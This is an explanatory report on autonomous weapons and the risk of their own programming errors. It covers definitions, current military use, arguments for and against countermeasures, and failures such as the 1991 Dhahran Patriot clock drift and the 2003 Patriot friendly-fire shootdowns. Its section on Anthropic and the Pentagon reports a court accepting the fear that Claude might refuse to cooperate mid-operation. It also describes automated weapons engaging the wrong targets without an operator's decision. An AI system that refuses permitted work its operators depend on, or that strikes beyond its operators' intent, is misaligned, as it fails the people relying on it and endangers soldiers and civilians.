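# Autonomous weapons and their own programming errors: are countermeasures needed?

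## What is an autonomous weapon, and how far do armed forces rely on AI?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Navies have had guns of this kind since the 1970s, to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to aim at. Software can now recognise a wider range of things, and image-recognition models run on computers small enough for a cheap drone. Armed forces and their suppliers have begun to try these models against vehicles and people.

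An autonomous weapon can fail because an enemy jams or deceives it, or because of a fault in its own programming. If the programming is at fault, there may be no person to intervene before the weapon strikes. Armed forces can prepare for such faults by testing the weapon before use, building limits into it, keeping an operator who can stop it, or accepting legal limits on where and against what it may fire. People disagree about how much each measure helps and whether anything beyond ordinary testing is necessary.

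### The steps of an attack

Suppose an armoured vehicle stands at the edge of a village, and a commander wants to destroy enemy armour in that area. A person or a machine first has to detect the vehicle, which means noticing an object among the trees. They then have to identify it as an enemy armoured vehicle and not a tractor, and select it from the other objects as the one to attack. After that, someone has to decide whether to go ahead, given who else is nearby, and the last step is the strike.

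In a decision-support system, software proposes or ranks targets, and people order the attack. The software might search hours of drone video, find a vehicle and put it on a list with coordinates and a priority. An officer picks it from the list, and a separate weapon, perhaps an ordinary guided bomb, strikes it. The software does not release the weapon, but if it labels a tractor as a tank and the officer accepts the label, the bomb still hits the tractor.

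A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, an operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and the weapon can then follow and hit it on its own, even if the radio link breaks. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a March 2026 explainer from Transformer, gives the example of the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine that completes the attack by itself once a person has chosen the target.

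The operator of an autonomous weapon sets an area, the kinds of target and perhaps a time limit, then launches it and doesn't have to do anything more. The weapon searches the area, and when it finds a vehicle, it compares it with the kinds of target on its list. A calculation, typically of whether the match is good enough, determines whether the weapon strikes. The operator has to judge before launch, without having seen the vehicle, who else is likely to be near it.

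| Step | Decision-support system | Semi-autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software | Software or operator | Software |
| Identify | Software proposes, people check | Software or operator | Software |
| Select | Software ranks, people choose | Operator | Software |
| Decide | People | Operator | Software, within limits set before launch |
| Strike | A separate weapon, on people's orders | Software guides the weapon | Software guides the weapon |

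Much of the debate instead describes human control in terms of a loop. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot attack until that person acts, "on the loop" when the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon keeps a person in the loop to select targets, while an autonomous weapon may have a person on the loop or nobody at all. These labels are rough, since "on the loop" covers both someone with two seconds to stop a gun and someone with ten minutes to recall a drone.

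### Why states disagree about the definition

The definition in the opening sentence follows the US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers any weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The 2012 version used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy organisation, noted that the new text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to matter little.

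Whether a weapon is autonomous also depends on what counts as selecting a target. The Department of Defense considers a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Selecting a general class of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. So a drone that an operator sends against a column of tanks on the screen is semi-autonomous, but a drone set to attack any tank of that model in the valley is autonomous, even though the two could have the same hardware and most of the same software.

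Other governments define the term differently. France has reserved it for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which excludes almost every weapon now in service. The British defence ministry distinguishes "automated" systems, which can carry out complicated tasks, from "autonomous" ones, which can choose a course of action without human oversight. In September 2026 the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed to describe them as weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. This is closer to the American definition, though some commentators still consider the American one wider because it explicitly includes supervised weapons.

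The disagreement is partly technical, because autonomy comes in degrees. Transformer reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross found in 2019 that there was no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems. The disagreement probably also reflects states' interests, since any future ban or restriction will apply to whatever the definition covers. A wide definition, which suits states that want strict rules, can take in ship-defence guns that navies regard as indispensable, or even land mines, which the American directive excludes by name. States that field such weapons therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow one.

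### Two senses of "programming error"

In the narrow sense, a programming error is a coding fault, a mistake in the written instructions. For example, a commander might confine a drone to the north bank of a river, but the drone would search the south bank because a programmer had typed "less than" instead of "greater than" in the line that compares the drone's position with the river's. A colleague who read that line would see the mistake and could correct it in a minute.

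In the broad sense, a programming error is any fault in code, specification, data or training that makes a weapon act against its commander's intent. Andreas Hellander, who runs the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. A model that learned from pictures of vehicles against sand may fail to tell a military truck from a delivery van between apartment blocks. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Reviewing the code may not reveal the problem, because every line can be correct.

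The Department of Defense lists "software coding errors" as one of many causes of failure, along with human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Enemy jamming and decoys fall outside even the broad sense of programming error, although a poorly trained model is presumably easier to deceive. Whatever the cause, the danger is what the directive calls an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The broad sense is the relevant one for countermeasures, because armed forces that looked only for coding faults would miss the kind of error that image recognition introduces.

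### Where armed forces use such systems now

On the public evidence, armed forces rely heavily on AI to find targets, but much less to attack them without a person's decision. Older weapons are well documented, while the evidence for the newest cases is largely claims by one company or one side in a war.

Ship-defence guns are an undisputed example of weapons that can fire autonomously. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, has an automatic mode in which it detects and fires at incoming missiles or aircraft that meet criteria the crew has set. The mode exists because a missile skimming the sea leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot. The crew can watch and switch the gun off, so they are on the loop. Similar systems protect tanks by shooting at approaching rockets. All of these systems defend a small space around themselves against targets that the designers can describe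 with a few measurements.

The Harpy, an Israeli munition in service since the 1990s, searches for its targets. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes it as able to detect and attack radar transmitters whose locations were unknown at launch. The operator therefore chooses a class of target rather than a particular radar, which makes the Harpy autonomous under the American definition. It predates the drones of the 2020s that have been called the first machines to choose their own targets. The newer drones add recognition by camera, which can be directed at people.

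The largest use of AI so far is in decision support. During the American campaign against Iran in early 2026, US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to reach that pace. The main one was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that US forces use for intelligence, targeting and damage assessment. A White House tally in April put the total above 13,000 targets in 38 days.

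Central Command has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools and has said that people made the final targeting decisions. The confirmation is reliable, but the assurance about human decisions rests on the military's own word, as do the target counts. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer for each, because many staffs worked in parallel and may have prepared targets long before the war. The published totals do not show how many targets the software proposed or how long anyone spent checking them. Investigators have been looking into whether AI played a part in the strike on a school in Minab.

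In a January 2026 demonstration in Sweden, a small aircraft carried out every step of an attack using its onboard systems. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors is developing ALMA, a cheap loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack), and Scaleout supplied the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest among the objects it found, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds. People had set the mission's limits, a person pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not have to step in. TechRadar adds that the radio link stayed up throughout, so the pilot could have taken over at any point, and the flight did not test how the drone behaves when nobody can intervene.

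The demonstration took place, but the account of its last seconds comes from Scaleout and press reports. Scaleout's company page *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* refers to an "ALMA Demo" at the Bofors winter event, with target detection and prioritisation on board. TechRadar points out that the Bofors release about the event does not mention a strike. Tom's Hardware notes that the demonstrations precede any NATO procurement order or combat deployment.

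Scaleout's technical post *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) shows how such software goes through the steps. An image model labels objects in the camera picture and gives each label a confidence score. The software then estimates each object's distance by comparing its apparent size with the known size of that type of vehicle. It ranks the candidates by a weighted score, and the drone heads for the top one. If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and looks again. All this runs on a small Nvidia board at about 30 milliseconds per image, and Scaleout reports position estimates accurate to within one or two metres, at −18 °C over snow. These are the company's own figures, from a strike demonstration that Tom's Hardware treats as separate from the ALMA flight; the target types also differ. Because the distance estimate depends on the label, a drone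 that mistakes a van for a missile launcher will also misjudge where the van is.

The best-known claim of combat use without any human control appeared in June 2026, when New Scientist reported an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He described a single test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) reproduces his words in English: "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video." Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

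Nearly all of this account depends on Kokhanovskyy's testimony. He was not at the test, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, and the defence ministry did not answer the magazine's questions. No recording of the attacks exists, so the conclusion that these drones killed the soldiers is an inference from the scene. The date is also uncertain. Tyson (2026), in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, places the test in 2024, but Kokhanovskyy connected it with a counteroffensive near Bakhmut, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive there was in 2023.

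He also said that the technology saw no wider use. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, another Ukrainian account, attributes this to a defence-ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Officials and manufacturers were discussing whether to relax the ban. A Ukrainian drone officer with no part in the test told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved. If the story is true and one of the ten drones had attacked the wrong person, the unit could have learned of it only from what the piloted drones happened to find.

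In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the wreck contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and that Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded the drone had guided itself fully autonomously. The report is second-hand, but the deaths and the parts can be confirmed physically. Full autonomy is an inference by commanders on one side of the war. A missing antenna would rule out an operator during the flight, but someone could still have chosen the target before launch and used the cameras only to steer the drone to it, much as a cruise missile finds a programmed building. Investigators would have to recover the software to see whether it specified a particular place or a class of things to attack.

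## Why prepare for a weapon's own errors, and who disagrees?

The argument for countermeasures doesn't depend on autonomous weapons being especially bad at their job. It has four premises:

1. Armed forces are giving software more of the work of finding and attacking targets.
2. Engineers cannot remove every programming error before a weapon goes into use.
3. One error can kill many people before anyone reacts.
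4. Preparing for errors costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all of these claims are true, armed forces should prepare for errors they cannot yet name. Few people on any side dispute that military use of AI is growing. The claim about cost is probably the weakest, because it depends on how likely a large accident is, and too few autonomous weapons have been in use to measure that.

### The 2008 report for the US Navy

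Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) made an early version of this argument in *Autonomous Military Robotics*. The US Navy's research office paid for the report, which aims to guide work on military robots rather than stop it. By then, a computer-controlled gun had killed nine soldiers in South Africa.

The report gives several reasons why errors will remain. Teams of programmers write millions of lines of code, and no member knows the whole program, so its parts may interact in ways nobody has tried. Robots that learn add to the difficulty, because if designers could predict what a robot would learn, they could program it directly. Test ranges are also simpler than battlefields. Lin and colleagues conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to certify any robot as free of errors.

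One consequence, which they call the "first-generation problem," is that people find out what mistakes a new kind of robot makes only after it has made them. The maker of an office program can send out a correction when users complain, but the first error anyone notices in a weapon may kill someone.

The report uses the North American blackout of 2003 to show how fast an error can spread. A fallen tree set off a chain of automatic shutdowns that cut power to tens of millions of people, and engineers had practically no time to step in. Lin and colleagues worry that fast military systems could set off a similar chain.

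Their main remedy is long, realistic testing in stages, followed by a gradual introduction, perhaps beginning in areas of heavy fighting that civilians have left. They would accept deploying a robot once tests indicate that its mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. This standard relies heavily on testing, despite the limits they describe in the same report. They also favor caution because an early disaster could turn the public against the technology and hold it back, as they think happened with genetically modified food.

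### Scharre's case about large accidents

An average may not show how mistakes are distributed. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, focuses mainly on rare but very large failures. Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly and lawfully most of the time, then asks how its risk differs from that of a semi-autonomous weapon doing the same job.

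In his account, operators control a weapon by predicting what it will do and correcting it when the prediction turns out wrong. The damage from a failure therefore depends on how hazardous the task is in its surroundings and how long the failure lasts before someone corrects it. For example, a self-driving car that fails on a closed track is less dangerous than one that fails in a crowded street.

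A hypothetical case shows how much that time matters. Suppose an army has 200 drones in the air, each with two small bombs, and a fault makes every drone attack a wrong vehicle once every ten minutes. If headquarters notices and recalls the drones just after the first round, they will have made 200 wrong attacks. If nobody can reach them, they will make 400, stopping only when they run out of bombs. If operators had to approve each target, some might still accept the wrong ones, but others would presumably refuse and raise the alarm.

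The case assumes that all 200 drones go wrong together, which is what worries Scharre most. Weapons of one type run the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them. When several units or safeguards fail together from one cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

He grants that people also make mistakes and commit atrocities in war, and that better design and testing would reduce the risk. He doesn't think design and testing can eliminate it, because he believes complicated systems eventually fail however careful their makers are. In his view, autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet when he wrote, so he reasoned about how such systems fail and could not support his case with a count of accidents.

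### A thousand gunners and a thousand copies of one program

Suppose an army can defend its bases with 1,000 gunners or 1,000 automatic guns. Each gunner has a 1% chance of firing at the wrong target during a battle, independently of the others. The guns all run the same program, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every gun fire at the wrong target in that battle.

The gunners and the guns both average 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 errors. For the gunners, the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), about 3, so the army can expect roughly 7 to 13 errors in most battles. The guns make 1,000 errors in one case out of 100 and none in the rest.

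| | 1,000 gunners | 1,000 copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of no errors at all | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of 30 or more errors | About 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100 |

Real cases fall somewhere in between. Gunners share training, orders and bad intelligence, so their errors are somewhat correlated. Copies of a program see different scenes, and a fault may show up only in some of them. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two gunners' errors, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means they always err together, raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to about 10.4.

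If the averages match, the army can ignore the difference as long as each error does the same harm, the army can absorb the worst case, and it will fight so many battles with so many different programs that the results even out. It seems unlikely that all three conditions will hold. An army that can keep fighting after losing ten soldiers to its own guns may collapse if it loses a thousand in an afternoon, and a thousand shots across a tense border could start a war. The army may also fight only one war with one fleet of guns, and then the average won't match what actually happens.

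The result can reverse if the army has time to catch the fault. Suppose the army switches on only one gun a day and checks what it hits. A shared fault would appear on the first day, and the army would keep the other 999 guns switched off until someone had repaired the program. The average number of errors would fall to 1 × 0.01, or one hundredth, compared with ten for the gunners. A single repair would also fix every copy, whereas no one can correct a thousand gunners at once. A shared fault is therefore most dangerous when many copies act at the same time and nobody can stop them quickly.

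The example also gives a rough way to judge whether a countermeasure is worthwhile. A cut-off that stops every gun after 50 wrong shots would lower the average from 10 errors to 0.5. The army should want it if the benefit of preventing those 9.5 errors outweighs the cut-off's drawbacks, including any battle in which it stops guns that were working properly.

### How quickly people caught errors in trading software

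Financial markets have given fast software control over large sums of money for years, and two accidents show how little time people may have.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. American regulators later traced the start of the collapse to one automated program that was selling a large block of futures contracts without regard to price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which pushed the price down further. An automatic five-second pause in trading at the Chicago futures exchange helped end the fall. Each program may have done what its owner wanted, and the trouble came from how the programs reacted to one another.

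Knight Capital, a trading firm, had a more ordinary fault. On 1 August 2012 it started using new software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of the firm's eight servers, where old code became active again and sent out a flood of unintended orders. In about 45 minutes Knight made some four million trades and lost more than $460 million on them. Its staff were at their desks and could see that something was wrong. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, they responded by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the losses worse.

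In some ways an error in war would be harder to contain than one in a market. Deaths cannot be reversed as exchanges reversed thousands of trades after the 2010 collapse. No referee can halt both sides in a battle the way an exchange can halt trading for everybody. Knight's managers could watch their losses grow, but a commander who has lost contact with a drone may not see what it has done until someone inspects the ground.

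In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, limited only by money, while a drone has to fly to its target and many drones can be used only once. A faulty fleet would probably do its damage over minutes or hours, limited by its ammunition, so people might have time to react if they could see the fault and still reach the weapons. The comparison fits best where weapons fire fast and often, as ship-defence guns do, or where one side's automatic weapons respond to the other's.

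### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to supply its Claude AI models for fully autonomous weapons. It already provided them to the US Department of Defense for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding these weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

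On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the guardrails such weapons need do not exist yet. He meant weapons that leave people out of the loop entirely, a narrower category than the American government's definition of autonomous weapons covers. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, so he did not reject them permanently. He added that Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

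Amodei was judging his own company's kind of product and risked losing a large customer by doing so, so his view deserves some weight. But he gave no error rates, and his claim concerns large general-purpose models like Claude. Many armed drones run much smaller programs that only recognise objects in a picture, and these may be more or less reliable than Claude at that task.

The Pentagon's first reply was mostly about who should decide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). The German broadcaster DW quotes him adding that the military did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the two sides disagreed more about whether a supplier could rule out such weapons in advance than about what to build now.

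Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later argued for the weapons themselves. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which he imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile that a human operator might be unable to pick out by eye. He considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would take place in space and target an attacking object. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for cases like these, but that he could not predict every use for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

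Michael's examples are persuasive for defensive weapons that fire at missiles or drones. They are less so for a weapon that searches a valley for tanks, because there are more kinds of objects it could confuse, and people may be living nearby.

On 27 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its work, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The department used two laws to do this, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. A federal court in California ruled for the company in August. According to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

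On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Both results can stand because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), from the law firm Steptoe, reports that the judges accepted the department's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Their evidence included one occasion when Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

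Anthropic and the Pentagon had both called Claude unreliable. Anthropic thought it might endanger soldiers and civilians if it chose targets, and the Pentagon thought it might stop working when soldiers needed it. Neither ruling settles how often Claude would choose the wrong target.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the government. The court had announced no decision by late November.

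Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development. This is much broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement.

### People make mistakes too

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects that critics compare machines with perfection when they should compare them with soldiers. Soldiers get frightened and exhausted, and some kill out of revenge. A robot has no need to shoot first to save its own life. He argues that refusing to use a machine that obeys the laws of war more often than people do would lead to more civilian deaths.

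Lin and colleagues adopt Arkin's standard and support it with a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of whom reported mistreating a civilian when it wasn't necessary. The survey is good evidence that soldiers behave badly, but it isn't evidence of how robots would behave. Some examples in their report favour robots and others favour soldiers. A tense soldier might shoot a girl who runs towards him after a ball, while a robot would feel no fear. But a robot might mistake a child's ice-cream cone for a gun, which few soldiers would do.

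Even if Arkin is right about the average, the example of the thousand guns shows that the worst days can be much worse even when the average is lower. His argument also gives no reason to leave out countermeasures. If a machine already errs less often than a soldier, a device that stops it after its first few errors would make it safer still, provided the device doesn't stop it too often. Arkin's point is a serious objection to a countermeasure that hands the decision back to a tired or frightened person.

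### Commanders don't want weapons that fail

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has written about autonomous weapons with Scharre and later worked on Pentagon policy for them, stresses that armed forces have their own reasons to be careful. A weapon that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition, leaves the enemy unharmed and may kill the soldiers who launched it. Armed forces should therefore test such weapons thoroughly and keep unreliable ones out of use, without needing outside pressure.

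The incentive is real, and it is probably strongest for frequent failures that hurt the commander's own side. It is weaker when the victims are civilians far from the unit, or when nobody checks what the weapon hit. It may hardly operate at all for a rare fault shared across a fleet, because the fleet can work perfectly for years, and during that time every commander would honestly report that the weapon was reliable.

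Commanders also don't decide alone. Lin and colleagues write that the US Congress required a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015, and they warn that such deadlines encourage rushing. Competition with China now has a similar effect. Horowitz may well be right that armed forces will want countermeasures, but those forces still need to know which ones to build and find the time to build them.

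### Ordinary weapon safety may be enough

Brian Hall, writing in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* in 2017, argues that the safety practices armed forces have long used for dangerous machines can cover autonomous weapons too. Safety engineers list the ways a weapon could cause harm, estimate how severe and how likely each one is, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. A senior official has to sign off on any serious risk that is left. On this view, engineers need to apply the usual method carefully to autonomous weapons, and talk of a special danger mostly adds alarm.

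Much of this seems right. The usual method already produces countermeasures, such as a fuse that cannot arm until a shell has left the barrel, and it should catch many coding faults. But failure rates are harder to estimate for software. Engineers can estimate how often a metal spring breaks by testing many springs. A program doesn't wear out, and its chance of failing depends on the situations in which it is used. With a model trained on images, engineers may not even be able to list the possible failures, since reading the code may not reveal them.

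Hall's objection and the case for countermeasures may differ less than they appear to. If ordinary practice includes assuming that the software will sometimes make unforeseen errors and limiting the damage they do, it already includes what Scharre asks for. But if it means approving a weapon once the known hazards look small, it doesn't cover errors that nobody has thought of.

### Countermeasures may not be enough

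Campaigners for a treaty object for a different reason, fearing that countermeasures would make autonomous weapons look acceptable when no safeguard could make them so. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), written after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, gives several grounds for opposing the weapons. The weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from fighters because they miss subtle signs of a person's intentions. Their opacity would make it difficult to hold an operator or developer responsible. Biases in the software could also cause more harm to women, people of colour and people with disabilities.

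The article doesn't claim that every safeguard must fail, and it supports a draft treaty "banning and regulating" the weapons, which could allow some of them under rules. But part of its argument would hold however much the engineering improved. A cut-off that limits a faulty drone to two wrong attacks doesn't settle who should be held responsible for them. Lin and colleagues considered making the commanding officer responsible for everything, but noted that this could be unfair if poor testing had let the fault through.

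This argument against countermeasures is stronger for some weapons than for others. If states obeyed a ban on drones that hunt people in towns, the ban could prevent more harm than any device inside the drones. But a ban would do nothing about the automatic guns that navies already have and intend to keep, or about the weapons of states that refuse to sign. Those weapons would still contain programming errors, and their crews and anyone nearby would still need some protection from those errors.

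## What has gone wrong with automated weapons so far?

Few failures of automated weapons are publicly documented, and most of them involve air defence, where computers have tracked targets and guided missiles for decades. Crews supervised nearly all of these systems, so the failures are better evidence of how software errors combine with human decisions than of how a weapon behaves on its own.

### Dhahran, 1991

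On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriots, radar-guided missiles that shoot down aircraft and other missiles, was protecting the air base there but never fired at the Scud. The General Accounting Office, which audits government work for the US Congress, interviewed the Army's engineers and checked the code. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traces the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

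A Patriot radar first searches the sky for an object that behaves like a Scud. The computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last sighting to predict where the object should be next, and looks only in a small area around that point, called the range gate. The computer confirms the object as a Scud if it turns up there, but if the range gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing and doesn't track the missile.

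The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds before using it. One tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer, a 1970s design, held numbers in 24 binary digits and lost whatever didn't fit. Each tick came out about 0.000000095 seconds short, and the shortfalls added up for as long as the battery stayed on:

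100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances come from GAO and imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because a Patriot loses track of a Scud after about 20 hours of accumulated error, and this battery had accumulated error for 100 hours.

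The Army knew about the drift before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had moved by 20% after eight hours. Engineers wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but nobody used the data to work out how long a battery could run before it could no longer detect Scuds. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

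As GAO points out, the crew could have prevented the failure by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken under five minutes a day, but GAO doesn't report that anyone told the crews to do it. Officials had assumed that no one would run a battery for so long.

That assumption came from the weapon's original purpose. Its designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it sat in one place for days and faced much faster targets. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long use.

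The Patriots had no built-in recorders, and American commanders had declined to attach portable ones for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. The Army learned of the drift only because the Israelis did attach them. At Dhahran, unlike in the other cases, the weapon failed to fire, so a countermeasure that only stops a weapon from shooting would not have protected the soldiers in the barracks.

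### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile systems fired at aircraft on their own side. In the early hours of 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. Programmers had based the classification rule on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made it so broad that a Tornado starting its descent matched it. The board of inquiry thought a much tighter rule, limited to what Iraq was known to have, would have been better.

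The computer also took into account that the aircraft hadn't answered an electronic challenge. Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device, which replies to a radio signal with a code. The Tornado's device had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. A second, simpler code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified the Tornado, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

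The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The ministry describes the crew as fully trained, though on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. The Register (2004) quotes a harsher description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology". An Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) attributes part of the problem to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air.

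On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. This time the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile, an error that Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, attributes to "ghost tracks". When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the path of a missile that didn't exist. According to Scharre, the crew brought their launchers to readiness without realising that the system, then in automatic mode, would fire. If so, the people in charge never made a separate decision to shoot, which makes this the closest case on the list to a fully autonomous error.

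Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery, killing no one. This incident explains why published error rates differ. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted two incidents, or 18% of engagements, which is consistent with two wrong firings and nine at real missiles. Ding counts three incidents out of 12, or 25%, by including the F-16 attack, although the Patriot was the target in that case.

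The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put these high percentages in context. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Two wrong shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. There were so many friendly flights that even a rare mistake could account for a large share of the firings.

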